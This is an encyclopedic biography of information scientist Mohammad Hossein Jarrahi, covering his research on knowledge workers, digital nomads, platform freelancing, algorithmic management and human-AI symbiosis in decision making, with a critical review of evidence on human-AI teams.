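# Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi: career and research on AI and work

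## Education and career at Chapel Hill

Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi is an information scientist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) who studies how digital systems change work. He has studied consultants who trade advice online, people who work while they travel, freelancers who find clients through websites and, since 2017, artificial intelligence. Researchers on AI and work cite him mainly for a 2018 article in the management journal *Business Horizons*, in which he proposed that people and AI divide an organization's decisions according to what each does better. LaFaro (2024), in *An Unexpected Colleague*, a profile for UNC's research office, counted it among his most-cited papers. The timing probably helped, since Jarrahi took up the question about five years before OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made it common.

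### From Tehran to Syracuse

Jarrahi learned to program before he studied organizations. He told LaFaro that he began writing code in high school and helped the school put its report cards online, and that his father, an IT manager, steered him towards managing information systems rather than building them. According to the vita at the end of his doctoral dissertation, Jarrahi (2013), *Social Technologies and Informal Knowledge Sharing within and across Organizations*, he studied for a bachelor's degree in public administration at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran from 2000 to 2005. In 2001 and 2002 he also worked as a web developer for Afranet, where he designed an office automation system to reduce paper use. In 2006 he completed a master's in the analysis, design and management of information systems at the London School of Economics, with a distinction awarded to the top 8% of the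 class.

His master's dissertation foreshadowed some of his later work. In a short biography for IFIP WG 8.2, an international working group on information systems and organizations, he explained that he had examined how people used course management systems, the software universities use to run classes. He drew on structuration theory, a sociological theory that people both follow and remake rules and habits whenever they act. On that view, researchers have to observe how people use a program to learn its effects, because a list of its features isn't enough to determine them.

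In 2007 Jarrahi started a doctorate at Pennsylvania State University under Steve Sawyer, who studies how organizations take up new information technologies. Sawyer left for Syracuse University after Jarrahi's first year, and Jarrahi went with him. Jarrahi later told Syracuse's School of Information Studies that he had moved to keep working with Sawyer, but that the school suited him because everyone on his dissertation committee had a background in work and technology. Before the dissertation he assisted Sawyer on a study of how tabletop computing developed, with Microsoft's Surface project as the case, and on another of the informal network between Syracuse and the bank JPMorgan Chase. In both he studied ties between people that seldom appear on an organization chart, and he continued with that subject in his own research.

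### The dissertation

The dissertation, which he completed in May 2013, concerns knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of using expertise and judgment to solve problems or produce information. These workers constantly need knowledge that their colleagues have, and Jarrahi asked what part "social technologies" play when they get it informally, outside the firm's reporting lines. He used the term broadly to include the telephone and email as well as Facebook, Twitter, LinkedIn and networks like Yammer that companies run for their own staff. Most earlier studies had examined one such tool at a time, which Jarrahi thought was a mistake because hardly anyone at work has only one.

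Jarrahi gathered his evidence from management consultants, whose work depends on quickly finding out what others already know. He interviewed 16 people in a pilot study in spring 2011 and 42 more between November 2011 and July 2012, for 43 minutes on average, and then shadowed five consultants at work. He deliberately recruited people who avoided social media as well as people who liked it, because a sample of enthusiasts would have made the tools look better than they were. He identified five practices from this material.

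| Practice | What the worker is after | Tools in use |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise locating | Knowledge that someone has already written down | Document repositories, wikis |
| Expert locating | A person who has knowledge that nobody has written down | Email, forums, Yammer, Twitter, LinkedIn, company portals |
| Reaching out | The same kind of knowledge, from someone the worker already knows well | Telephone, email, instant messaging, Twitter |
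| Instrumental socializing | New contacts, with no immediate problem to solve | Blogs, Facebook, LinkedIn, Twitter |
| Horizon broadening | Business and technology trends beyond the job in hand | Twitter, LinkedIn, Facebook, blogs |

His main finding was that none of the five practices relied on a single tool, although Twitter served four of them. Consultants used several tools, and the value of each depended on which others they had. They began using a new tool regularly only if it did something better than the ones they already used. They also combined tools, and could find someone's name with one and start the conversation with another.

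Jarrahi therefore advised firms to connect their tools and let staff choose among them. He argued that a single platform would take away combinations that people had worked out for themselves. His advice contradicted some of the software marketing of the day, including Yammer's advertising, which presented the product as a single replacement for a firm's other channels.

Employers also influenced how workers used social media. Because consultants handled confidential client material, most of their firms set rules on what employees could share. Some other employers, such as financial institutions, were stricter. Use varied too with a worker's role, temperament and enthusiasm for technology. Age alone was a poor guide to who would use social media. Jarrahi's account allows for young people who were reluctant to use the new tools and older people who were passionate about them, although business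 writers at the time expected the young to bring social media into the office.

It is hard to tell how far these findings apply beyond consulting. A handful of managers with links to Syracuse introduced most of the interviewees, and the sample was weighted towards the advisory side of the business. Jarrahi noted that people in interviews forget things and make their reasons sound neater than they were, and that he had studied his subjects at only one point in time. He left it to later research to find out what the tools cost a firm and whether the firm gains when its employees share more. The five practices are a careful description of how consultants worked around 2012 and a reasonable hypothesis about other knowledge workers. He asked for larger quantitative studies to test them.

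### The sociotechnical approach

Jarrahi designed the study using a sociotechnical approach, which examines a technology together with the people, routines and organization around it because its effects depend on all of them. He explains the approach to his students with a comparison he repeated to LaFaro, in which the technology is an artificial heart and the organization is the patient's body. Bioengineers develop the heart and know more than anyone about how it works, but they do not know how to implant it. That requires a surgeon who understands both the device and the body, and Jarrahi tells his class, "You are the surgeon."

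He had worked out a fuller version with his adviser while still at Syracuse. In *Sociotechnical approaches to the study of Information Systems*, Sawyer and Jarrahi (2013) traced the word "sociotechnical" to the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, which dates from 1946. Researchers there objected to work designed around the machine. They wanted new equipment to leave employees with satisfying jobs and employees to have a say in the design. The finished chapter, Sawyer and Jarrahi (2014), appeared in the third edition of the *Computing Handbook*.

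The chapter's central idea is "mutual constitution", meaning that people and technologies shape each other and a researcher should not decide beforehand which matters more. This rules out technological determinism, the belief that a new system has a predictable "impact" on any firm that installs it. It also rules out the belief that a system's effects depend entirely on how people interpret it and not at all on its material properties. Sawyer and Jarrahi added that context is part of the explanation, so the same software may have different effects in different places and at different times. They also stressed collective action, meaning that the people around a system pursue some goals together and clash over others.

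The artificial heart analogy seems too simple from the sociotechnical view, which holds that people keep adapting a technology long after it arrives, rather than receiving a finished device as a surgeon does. A patient also has one overriding interest in the operation, while managers and employees may want different things from the same program. The analogy still supports the narrower point that someone can know everything about how a system works and be unable to make it work in an office.

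Sawyer and Jarrahi wrote that studies using this approach follow a process as it unfolds, without independent and dependent variables. Readers learn in detail how a change came about in one setting, but seldom how large the effect would be in another. Good studies of this kind also take time. Sawyer and Jarrahi complained that most research on information systems collects its data at a single point in time, and cited an older survey that put the share at nearly 90%. Jarrahi's dissertation, which he finished a month after the draft of the chapter, has the same fault, which he listed among its limitations.

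### Posts and awards at UNC

Jarrahi joined UNC's School of Information and Library Science (SILS) in 2013, the year he finished at Syracuse, according to the dates in Academic Tree's *Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi, Ph.D*, an online record of who trained whom in academia. UNC SILS's *Awards* page lists him as the 2015 faculty winner of the Deborah Barreau Award for Teaching Excellence, which goes to one member of the school's faculty each year based on student nominations. In 2017 he won a university-wide Tanner Award for Excellence in Undergraduate Teaching. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Twenty-four earn 2017 University Teaching Awards at Carolina* lists five faculty winners of the Tanner that year, and he was the only one from outside the College of Arts and Sciences.

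Both of his research prizes are best-article awards from *Business Horizons*. The award for 2018 went to the paper on AI and organizational decisions, and the award for 2023 went to one on AI and knowledge management, the field of his dissertation. According to *Beyond the AI Hype*, a profile from his school, UNC SILS, he advises businesses on adopting AI tools and uses workplace examples in his classes. He has also written for managers in *Harvard Business Review* and *MIT Sloan Management Review*.

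UNC's web pages give conflicting ranks for him. He was an associate professor in 2021, when UNC SILS's *Mohammad Jarrahi publishes new research on flexible work and algorithmic management* reported on an article he had published that July. In February 2024, LaFaro gave his title as McColl Term Associate Professor, a named post held for a fixed period. In September 2025, the Syracuse iSchool described him, in a profile based on an interview, as a full professor and the director of UNC's undergraduate information science program, so he was promoted between those last two dates. A copy of his Wikipedia article, *Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi*, gives the year as 2024, which is consistent with this, but no official source confirms it.

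Several pages still call him an associate professor, but they are probably out of date. Kenan Institute's *Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi*, from a business research institute at UNC, and Rethinc.Labs' *Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi*, from a UNC group where he is a research fellow, have the same biography word for word, so they count as a single old source. The Rethinc.Labs page even has "Professor" in the heading above the biography. UNC SILS's *People Directory*, an undated page from his own school, is stronger evidence, and it lists him as McColl Term Associate Professor and "Undergraduate Program Coordinator". Still, directories often lag behind promotions, and it is more likely that this one is out of date than that his old university got his rank wrong just after interviewing him. The coordinator's post looks like the directorship under another name.

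On July 1, 2026, UNC merged the School of Information and Library Science with the School of Data Science and Society to form the School of Data and Information Sciences. Provost Egerstedt named Stanley Ahalt as dean in the message *Carolina's School of Data and Information Sciences launches*. Information and Library Science is now a division of the new school, chaired by Christopher (Cal) Lee. Jarrahi is not among the seven leaders in the message, but it lists only the dean's team and division chairs, not the heads of individual programs. The undergraduate program should have continued after the merger, since UNC-Chapel Hill's *Collaboration is key for Carolina's newest school* states that every degree program from both schools remains intact. In September 2025, the last date for which his title is confirmed, Jarrahi was a full professor and director of the undergraduate information science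 program.

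## From mobile workers and digital nomads to algorithmic management

The consultants in Jarrahi's dissertation had employers who paid for the software, ran the network and set the rules. At Chapel Hill he turned to how people get work done when no organization supplies their tools and structure. He began with people who work on the move and went on to freelancers who find clients through websites. The freelancers had no boss, but software on those websites ranked and rated them and tracked their time. Jarrahi began to study what happens when software does a manager's job.

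### Work without an office

Mobile knowledge workers make their living from their expertise, as the consultants did, but their workplaces, hours, clients and projects keep changing. For *The interplay between information practices and information context*, Jarrahi and Thomson (2017) interviewed 31 of them in depth and identified five practices that let them work away from a central office. Their main finding was that these practices and the workers' surroundings shape each other. Jarrahi and his adviser, Steve Sawyer, had put this idea, called "mutual constitution", at the center of the sociotechnical approach. For example, someone who keeps losing the internet connection on trains might learn to download files the night before, which makes the train a place to work.

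A companion article, Nelson, Jarrahi and Thomson (2017), *Mobility of Knowledge Work and Affordances of Digital Technologies*, describes the fieldwork in more detail. It covers 33 workers, most of them from North Carolina's Research Triangle, including a realtor, an attorney, a writer, a web developer and an IT consultant. Eighteen were freelancers and the rest worked for organizations, about half of them small. Each gave an interview of 50 to 90 minutes. Twelve who moved around a lot also kept a diary for 7 to 10 days. Twice a day they answered questions about their work and tools, and uploaded photos of their surroundings and power source. The diaries captured some of what people forget in interviews, a weakness Jarrahi had noted in his dissertation. Nelson and her co-authors conceded, however, that people may behave differently when they know they have to record what they do.

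Only one of the five practices, ensuring access to information, dealt directly with files and documents. The other four depended mostly on know-how that people pick up by working in unfamiliar places. Office employees seldom need it, because someone else has already arranged their desk, connection and power supply. Mobile workers can lose any of these without warning, so Nelson and colleagues argued that these workers' tools must work independently of a central system.

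Jarrahi returned to these workers in later articles. In *Agency, Sociomateriality and Configuration Work*, Jarrahi and Nelson (2018) examined how the same technologies both enabled and constrained 37 mobile workers. In *Digital assemblages, information infrastructures, and mobile knowledge work*, Jarrahi, Sawyer and Erickson (2022) gave the name "digital assemblages" to the collections of tools that workers put together for themselves and alter as their circumstances change. The 2017 and 2018 samples are so similar in size and kind that they probably share many interviewees. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate studies would provide.

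Workers also have to pay for these collections and maintain them. In a 2021 article on flexible work, Jarrahi and his co-authors called a worker's laptop, phone, software and cloud services a "personal digital infrastructure". According to UNC SILS, they argued that the expense is likely to recur because clients ask for different tools and the technology keeps changing. An employer that leaves this expense to its workers may save money at first but lose it later, when security problems and incompatible programs interrupt the work. They wanted employers to invest more in these tools. Jarrahi had advised firms in his dissertation to let staff choose among tools, but the mobile workers, who had plenty of choice, had no IT department to support them.

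### Digital nomads

Digital nomads work online while moving from place to place. They differ from other mobile workers in how long they travel and in having no home base. The lifestyle was already fashionable when Nash, Jarrahi and colleagues published *Digital Nomads Beyond the Buzzword* (2018), but they found very little careful empirical research on it or on the technology behind it. Nomads were close to an extreme case for Jarrahi's question, since they often have neither an employer's systems nor a permanent desk. Forum Vies Mobiles, which studies mobility, drew on his work with Will Sutherland to describe how nomads improvise technical arrangements or ask friends and colleagues for help.

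Nomads have to organize their knowledge as well as their equipment. In 2019 Jarrahi, Phillips, Sutherland, Sawyer and Erickson wrote about a nomad's "personal knowledge ecology", roughly the mix of people, sources and tools a person uses to find, keep and share knowledge. A company does much of this for its employees, who can find old reports on its server or ask a colleague why a project failed. A nomad has to find substitutes for both and maintain them from one client to the next.

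Later research by others supports the idea that nomads do a great deal of work just to be able to work. *Conceptualising 'meta-work' in the context of continuous, global mobility* ties this "meta-work" to constant travel and the need to look professional, and contrasts it with the glossy picture of nomadic life in blogs and the media. It also suggests that outsiders underestimate the burden because nomads have good reason to hide it. A client who saw how precarious the arrangements were might hire someone else.

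### A freelancer on Upwork

Freelancers can get some of the missing structure from a digital labor platform, an online service that matches them with clients and sets the terms of their work together. Sutherland, who earned a master's degree at UNC in 2017, and Jarrahi studied Upwork, a large platform for professional freelancing. For *Work Precarity and Gig Literacies in Online Freelancing*, Sutherland, Jarrahi and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 freelancers and 19 clients and went through the platform themselves to see how it worked. They found that the platform appeared to make finding work steadier and more secure but imposed its own demands.

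A hypothetical translator who joins such a platform starts with no reviews, so she may accept a badly paid job to get one. Software matches workers with jobs and ranks them, and her rank affects which clients see her. Clients rate her after each job. Better ratings bring her more offers, and poor ones can eventually get her barred. On some jobs the platform also monitors how she spends her time. Platforms watch for workers and clients who deal directly to avoid the fee, too. Nobody tells her exactly how the software weighs any of this, so she has to work it out from what happens to her.

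Sutherland and his co-authors called the skills that freelancers develop "gig literacies". These include making good use of the platform's features and negotiating or working around its rules and controls. A freelance translator, for example, might turn down a client who looks likely to leave a harsh review, even if she needs the money. Freelancers also use the platform as one part of what the article calls a "personal holding environment", the supports that help an independent worker cope with insecurity.

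In a 2019 paper on Upwork, Jarrahi and Sutherland used the term "algorithmic competencies" for the skills workers need to understand and deal with an algorithm that affects their work. Gig literacies are broader and cover everything a person needs to know to make a living through a platform. The translator uses algorithmic competencies when she works out that a lost client has lowered her ranking and decides what to do about it. Jarrahi and Sutherland's main point was that workers form theories about the algorithm and change their behavior accordingly, rather than just receiving its decisions.

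Independent studies give this some support. *Resilience in the gig economy* concluded that digital skills are essential to a career in online freelancing because the platforms provide so little help. Bellesia (2023), in *Algorithms and their Affordances*, used interviews and other material from skilled freelancers on a major platform to explain why they respond differently to algorithmic scores. Some saw the score as a barrier, and others saw it as a way to get noticed, an extension of themselves or a rule of the game. Their behavior and feelings depended on how they saw it. This complicates the idea of competence a little, because two freelancers may understand a score equally well and still respond to it differently.

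### Software that manages

Jarrahi took the term "algorithmic management" from earlier research. The review *Algorithmic Management: From Technology to Politics and Theory* credits the concept to a 2015 paper by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft. They described software that takes on managerial functions and assigns, optimizes and evaluates people's work. According to the review, the concept helped researchers answer the platforms' early claims that they were only technology companies.

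*Algorithmic management in a work context*, a 2021 article by Jarrahi, Lee, Sutherland, Gemma Newlands, Christine Wolf and Eliscia Kinder, applied the concept to ordinary employment and defined it as the delegation of managerial functions to algorithms. A program that forecasts demand from past sales and draws up shifts has taken over part of a store supervisor's job, even if she checks the schedule before posting it, whereas a spreadsheet that only stores the shifts she has chosen has not. Algorithmic management therefore includes systems that fall well short of replacing a manager. The scheduling program, for example, can't train a new cashier or settle a quarrel over who works on Christmas Eve.

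Jarrahi and colleagues argue that algorithmic management is partly a technology and partly a set of organizational choices. An employer decides where to use an algorithm, what goal to give it, which tasks it should take over, and whether a person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. They count skipping that review as a choice too. Their best example is a dispute at Stanford's medical center during the Covid-19 pandemic, when administrators got priority for vaccines over frontline doctors and the blame fell on "the algorithm", a simple decision tree that a committee had designed. By blaming its software, an organization can avoid explaining decisions that its own people made.

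#### Power

The article first discusses the balance of power between workers and managers. Gig companies such as Uber used algorithms from the start, so they had no existing relationship between managers and staff to disrupt. In a standard job, where someone works continuously for one employer, firms add the software to an existing hierarchy. Jarrahi and his co-authors observed that firms adopt it fastest where it gives managers more power. For instance, retail scheduling systems let stores assign work in small blocks at short notice, which exposes workers to stress, unstable incomes and conflict with family life. The observation is plausible, but the article doesn't compare adoption rates, and stores would also want these systems because they save on wages.

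Individual managers can lose power even as management as a whole gains it. People learn judgment mostly through practice, and a manager who only approves a program's recommendations gets less of it. The article cites a study of recruiters who used AI to find candidates. The tools helped them find new pools of talent and useful search terms, but the recruiters had too little control over the criteria behind the recommendations and sometimes missed the chance to develop their own strategies. This is some of the most useful evidence in the article because recruiters do the kind of work that many salaried employees do.

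#### Skills and resistance

Jarrahi and his co-authors extended the idea of algorithmic competencies from freelancers to employees in firms. They broadened it to include handling data, questioning an algorithm's output and, in some jobs, auditing or changing the algorithm itself, which a freelancer on Upwork cannot do. They worried that firms would train a few specialists and leave other employees to carry out decisions they used to help make.

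People's attitudes also limit what they learn. Some show "algorithm aversion" and stop using a program after they see it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than a person. In experiments the article cites, people were less reluctant when they could modify the program's answers. Others show "cognitive complacency" and accept its answers without asking how it reached them, especially under a heavy workload. The article calls both attitudes "oppositional", although complacent people follow the software's recommendations. It also concedes that complacency may really be helplessness. For example, an employee may understand that a schedule is unfair but have nobody to complain to, and more training would not solve that.

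#### Opacity

The third issue is opacity, the difficulty of finding out how an algorithm reaches its decisions. Some of it is technical, since even specialists can struggle to explain what a large neural network has done. The rest comes from organizations, which may keep a system secret for commercial reasons or let only developers and senior managers learn about it. Methods for explaining AI help with technical opacity, but the article notes that they often suit developers looking for errors better than workers who want to know why they lost a shift.

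A platform usually builds its own algorithms and can adjust them at any time. An ordinary firm often rents them from an outside supplier, so its managers may be unable to change the system or explain it to their staff. Information then stops passing from supplier to manager and from manager to worker. Jarrahi and his co-authors recommended regular audits and meetings in which workers help assess the systems, but expected workers to have to fight for the information.

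### From freelancers to employees

Jarrahi and his co-authors warned in 2021 that findings from gig work only partly transfer to standard firms. A platform uses algorithms as its main way of coordinating people. A standard firm already has supervisors, contracts and habits, and may hand over only a few managerial tasks to algorithms, partly because the systems are expensive and their returns uncertain. The interview studies are also limited because talking to twenty freelancers on one platform, such as Upwork, can show that a tactic exists but not how common it is, and people who quit the platform are harder to find than those who stayed.

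The finding that people study the software that manages them and adapt to it probably carries over to employees, but the tactics are less likely to. An employee can't turn down a difficult supervisor the way a freelancer can turn down a client, though she may be able to persuade the supervisor to overrule the software. Learning how the system works may even be harder inside a firm, because a scheduling tool in one company attracts little outside attention, whereas freelancers, journalists and researchers have spent years analyzing the big platforms.

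There was already evidence that algorithmic management had spread beyond platforms. *Algorithmic Management* credits a 2020 review by Kellogg and colleagues with showing this clearly and the 2021 article with developing the point. The 2021 article describes Amazon warehouses where software rated workers' speed and dismissed those who fell behind, and programs that recorded remote employees' keystrokes and screens during the pandemic. These cases show that employers use such systems, and some document harm, but they provide much less evidence about how employees learn to handle them. The article therefore called for ethnographic research, meaning long observation inside workplaces. It also cautioned that most existing studies concerned older, rule-based AI, so its account of workers' experience needs retesting on the systems firms use now.

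In 2023, Jarrahi gave managers more direct advice in *Algorithmic Management*, an article for *MIT Sloan Management Review* written with Lee and Mareike Möhlmann, who studies platform work at Bentley University. They noted that Uber and Lyft had automated nearly all of a traditional manager's functions, apart from handling some complaints and conflicts. They thought most standard firms were unlikely to follow because their work is more varied and complex. Microsoft's "productivity scores", for instance, showed managers how often employees sent email and attended video meetings. These scores measure quantity, so a manager still has to judge whether the work was good and whether two people's jobs are similar enough to compare.

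The three authors also warned that a firm that watches its staff too closely may lose them, along with its reputation. They asked employers to decide which duties an algorithm should have, not only which it could perform. Based on their research, they suggested giving software the narrow, repetitive work of coordination and leaving people the loosely defined decisions.

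## Human-AI symbiosis in organizational decisions

Jarrahi's 2023 advice to managers followed an argument he made five years earlier, when many people feared that smart machines would soon replace human decision makers. Jarrahi (2018) replied in *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* that people and AI are good at different parts of a decision and should share it. He called this partnership "human-AI symbiosis", after the biological term for two species that live together and help each other survive.

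### The argument of the 2018 article

Jarrahi distinguished between analytical decision making, which involves collecting information and reasoning through it logically, and intuitive decision making, which relies on imagination, creativity and gut instinct. According to LaFaro, Jarrahi held that AI excels at analysis and that intuition is a human strength.

He then described three conditions that make decisions hard in organizations. Under uncertainty, people face many alternatives and can't foresee where each will lead. Under complexity, the situation has many variables. Under equivocality, people interpret the same situation in conflicting ways and can't agree on a plan.

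Jarrahi concluded that AI should take the lead in handling complexity, which is largely a matter of processing information. More processing helps less under uncertainty, when nobody has the relevant information yet, or under equivocality, when people have the information but disagree about what it means. People should therefore have the larger role in those two conditions, though he expected people and AI to contribute in all three.

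LaFaro illustrated uncertainty with a company choosing between two investors. One is a startup that offers little money but a lot of freedom, and the other is an established corporation that offers more money but has specific goals for the next three years. AI can use data on each investor to weigh the pros and cons and pick the better one on paper. The owners can get to know the people they would work with and think about how those relationships would affect their plans.

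The same choice can also involve the other two conditions, complexity and equivocality. It is complex if each offer comes with long contracts that the owners want to compare with hundreds of earlier deals. AI can read all of this material, and the owners can decide what else it should look at, such as what happened to companies the corporation funded before. The choice is equivocal if one owner sees the corporation's goals as useful discipline and another sees them as the end of the company's independence. AI can set out the two interpretations, but the owners still have to negotiate and win each other's support.

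The argument is strongest for equivocality. Even a program that perfectly predicted how each deal would turn out couldn't settle the dispute, because the owners want different things and the company is theirs. The argument is weaker for uncertainty, because it depends on people judging situations with missing information better than AI does. That may have been true in 2018, but it can stop being true as AI improves. Jarrahi wrote that the human role in both "remains unquestionable", which was too strong for uncertainty.

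### Licklider's precedent

Jarrahi acknowledges that his idea of human-AI symbiosis draws on J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist who wrote about "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960. Licklider also proposed a division of labor in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work in between. The Syracuse iSchool's profile credits Jarrahi with coining the term "human-AI symbiosis", but at most he coined that exact phrase.

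Licklider wrote about human-computer symbiosis mainly with technical and scientific thinking in mind. Jarrahi applied the idea to managers and modern AI. Organization theorists had already written about uncertainty and equivocality, but Jarrahi added an account of whether the human or the AI should lead when a decision involves uncertainty, complexity, or equivocality.

Licklider expected the partnership between people and machines to continue for a long time, but he conceded that machines might eventually surpass people at most kinds of thinking. Jarrahi presented the human share of the work as lasting, so evidence that AI has become better than people at tasks he had reserved for them would weaken his argument more than Licklider's.

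### Automating and informating

A year later, Jarrahi's *In the Age of the Smart Artificial Intelligence* (2019) examined how AI affects the workers who use it. He borrowed two terms from Shoshana Zuboff, whose 1988 book studied the computerization of workplaces. A firm "automates" when it uses technology to do work faster and more efficiently. It "informates" when the technology also gives workers a fuller view of their work and the organization. For example, insurance software that estimates repair costs from photographs automates part of an adjuster's job. It would also informate if it showed the adjuster which kinds of damage her office usually underestimates.

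Jarrahi thought firms should start by automating routine tasks, because people learn little from doing them. For other tasks, he advised them to informate rather than fully automate. Zuboff had observed that bank employees who relied on a system with built-in banking procedures were likely to understand less of the financial logic behind their work. Jarrahi expected opaque AI to have the same effect. This is a problem for symbiosis because the people meant to contribute judgment may gradually lose it.

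His remedy was an "intelligent interface layer" through which the AI system would learn what a decision maker needs and the decision maker would learn how the system reaches its conclusions. Jarrahi also expected humans to keep doing some tasks. AI could find precedents for a lawyer, for instance, but he thought it could not devise a complete strategy for winning the case. He called fully automated systems in organizations "both implausible and unlikely", partly because the AI of 2019 worked only in narrow domains and often needed large numbers of training examples.

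### Different strengths and better teams

Jarrahi argues that people and AI have different strengths and that a team of both does better than either would alone. These claims are easy to confuse, but the first can be true without the second, because a team also needs a way to tell which member is right.

In a hypothetical set of 100 loan applications, an AI system correctly decides whether to approve or refuse 90, and a loan officer correctly decides 70. Both are wrong on only three, so someone who always knew whom to believe would get 97 right. The two disagree on 34 applications, and the AI is right on 27 of those. If the officer has the final say and can only guess whom to believe, she will get about 17 of the 34 right, for a total of about 80. That is better than her score alone but worse than the AI's. To beat the AI alone, she has to pick the right answer in more than 27 of the 34 disagreements,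 or about four times out of five.

### The lymph-node study

Jarrahi's favorite evidence that humans and AI do better together than alone comes from cancer diagnosis. He told LaFaro about a "recent study" of lymph node images in which the error rate was 7.5% for AI, 3.5% for pathologists, and 0.5% for the two together. The study dates from June 2016, nearly eight years before the profile, and Jarrahi had already cited it in his 2018 article.

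*Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) describes the winning entry in a competition to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The team trained its system on 270 slides from two Dutch hospitals, and the organizers tested it on another 130. One pathologist independently examined the same test slides.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by the "area under the curve", or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen slide with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen slide without it. The system scored 0.925, the pathologist 0.966 and the combination 0.995. Subtracting each from 1 gives the "error rates", so the percentages measure how often such a pair of slides would be ranked the wrong way round (7.5% for the system), not how often a diagnosis was wrong.

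The combination did so well because the system and the pathologist tended to make different mistakes. This is good evidence that their strengths differed, but weaker evidence about teamwork, because the researchers combined the two sets of predictions by calculation. Unlike the loan officer, the pathologist never had to decide whether to trust the AI's answer.

AI alone also soon matched the combination of AI and pathologist. *A Robust and Effective Approach Towards Accurate Metastasis Detection and pN-stage Classification* (2018) lists an AUC of 0.994 on the same test for a later Harvard and MIT system working without a pathologist. With only 130 slides, the difference between that and the combination's 0.995 means very little. The pathologist, who had greatly improved the 2016 system's result, had almost nothing to add to the later system's.

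### What experiments on teams found

A much larger body of evidence covers people who actually worked with AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis expresses the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A positive number means the human-AI team did better.

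| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better member alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

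On average, AI helped people, but the two together did worse than whichever was better alone. The result for decisions matters most here because Jarrahi's article is about decisions. Teams did better at creating content, such as text or images, though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was stronger alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with earlier experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, people become less useful as final judges when AI overtakes them,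 even if they still notice some things it misses.

The experiments are also a limited test of symbiosis. They left out tasks that neither partner can do alone, may not resemble how firms use AI, and predate most work on today's systems. Outperforming the better of the two partners is also not always the right standard. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, a firm mainly needs to know whether its people do better with AI than without it, and on average the people in the experiments did.

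Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, read the same studies more hopefully. The typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies in the meta-analysis gave such feedback. The average effect, relative to the better of the human or AI working alone, was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

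Explanations of the AI's answers seemed to help only when combined with feedback. The effect was +0.30 with both, again not clearly different from zero, and a clearly negative −0.31 with explanations alone. This fits Jarrahi's idea that workers and AI systems should learn about each other. But the evidence is correlational, since no experiment gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Berger and colleagues also note that people learn less from delayed or noisy feedback, which is common in business. A company that takes the corporation's money may wait years to learn whether it chose well, and it never finds out how the startup would have worked out.

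### The Microsoft diagnostic study

AI has since done much better than individual physicians on at least one demanding test of medical decisions. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. The system has to gather information about a patient, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains, whereas earlier medical AI usually received it all at once. MAI-DxO uses a simulated panel of medical experts to decide what to ask the patient, which tests to order and what to do next based on the results.

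The researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the study, describes how they turned each case into a series of steps, so physicians and AI both had to request information before diagnosing. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the cases. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

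The study compared AI with individual physicians, so it can't show whether a physician working with MAI-DxO would do better or worse than 83%. It also used simulated cases and left out teams of specialists, who might have done better than one physician. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital that will compare the system's assessments of patients with physicians' independent ones. That study will be more realistic, but it won't test collaboration if physicians and the system keep working separately.

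The results do weaken Jarrahi's claim that people and AI have different strengths. In his account of complexity, people decide where to look for information and AI processes what they find. MAI-DxO did both. It also worked under a form of uncertainty, since it had to act before it had all the facts. But the cases involved little equivocality, because each had a known correct diagnosis and nobody had to resolve conflicting wishes, such as those of a patient who wanted to avoid surgery and a family that wanted every treatment tried.

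### How the work is organized

Jarrahi's best reply would be that a team's results depend on how an organization divides the work. This would fit his sociotechnical approach, and in 2019 he had already written that what AI does for an organization depends on how people there understand it and put it into practice. In over 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI both worked on the whole problem. Jarrahi had instead proposed that each lead on the parts it does better.

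Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was +0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain. Vaccaro and colleagues called for research on better ways to combine people and AI, and thought decisions might improve if AI handled only the parts where it was clearly better.

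Jarrahi's reply is reasonable, but it makes his claim more modest. Firms might achieve symbiosis with the right arrangement, but they can't assume it will follow from pairing a person with an AI system. He would also have to specify the arrangement in advance, because otherwise he could blame any failure on poor organization. And a firm would have to keep revising the arrangement, since AI may overtake people at parts of the job from one year to the next.

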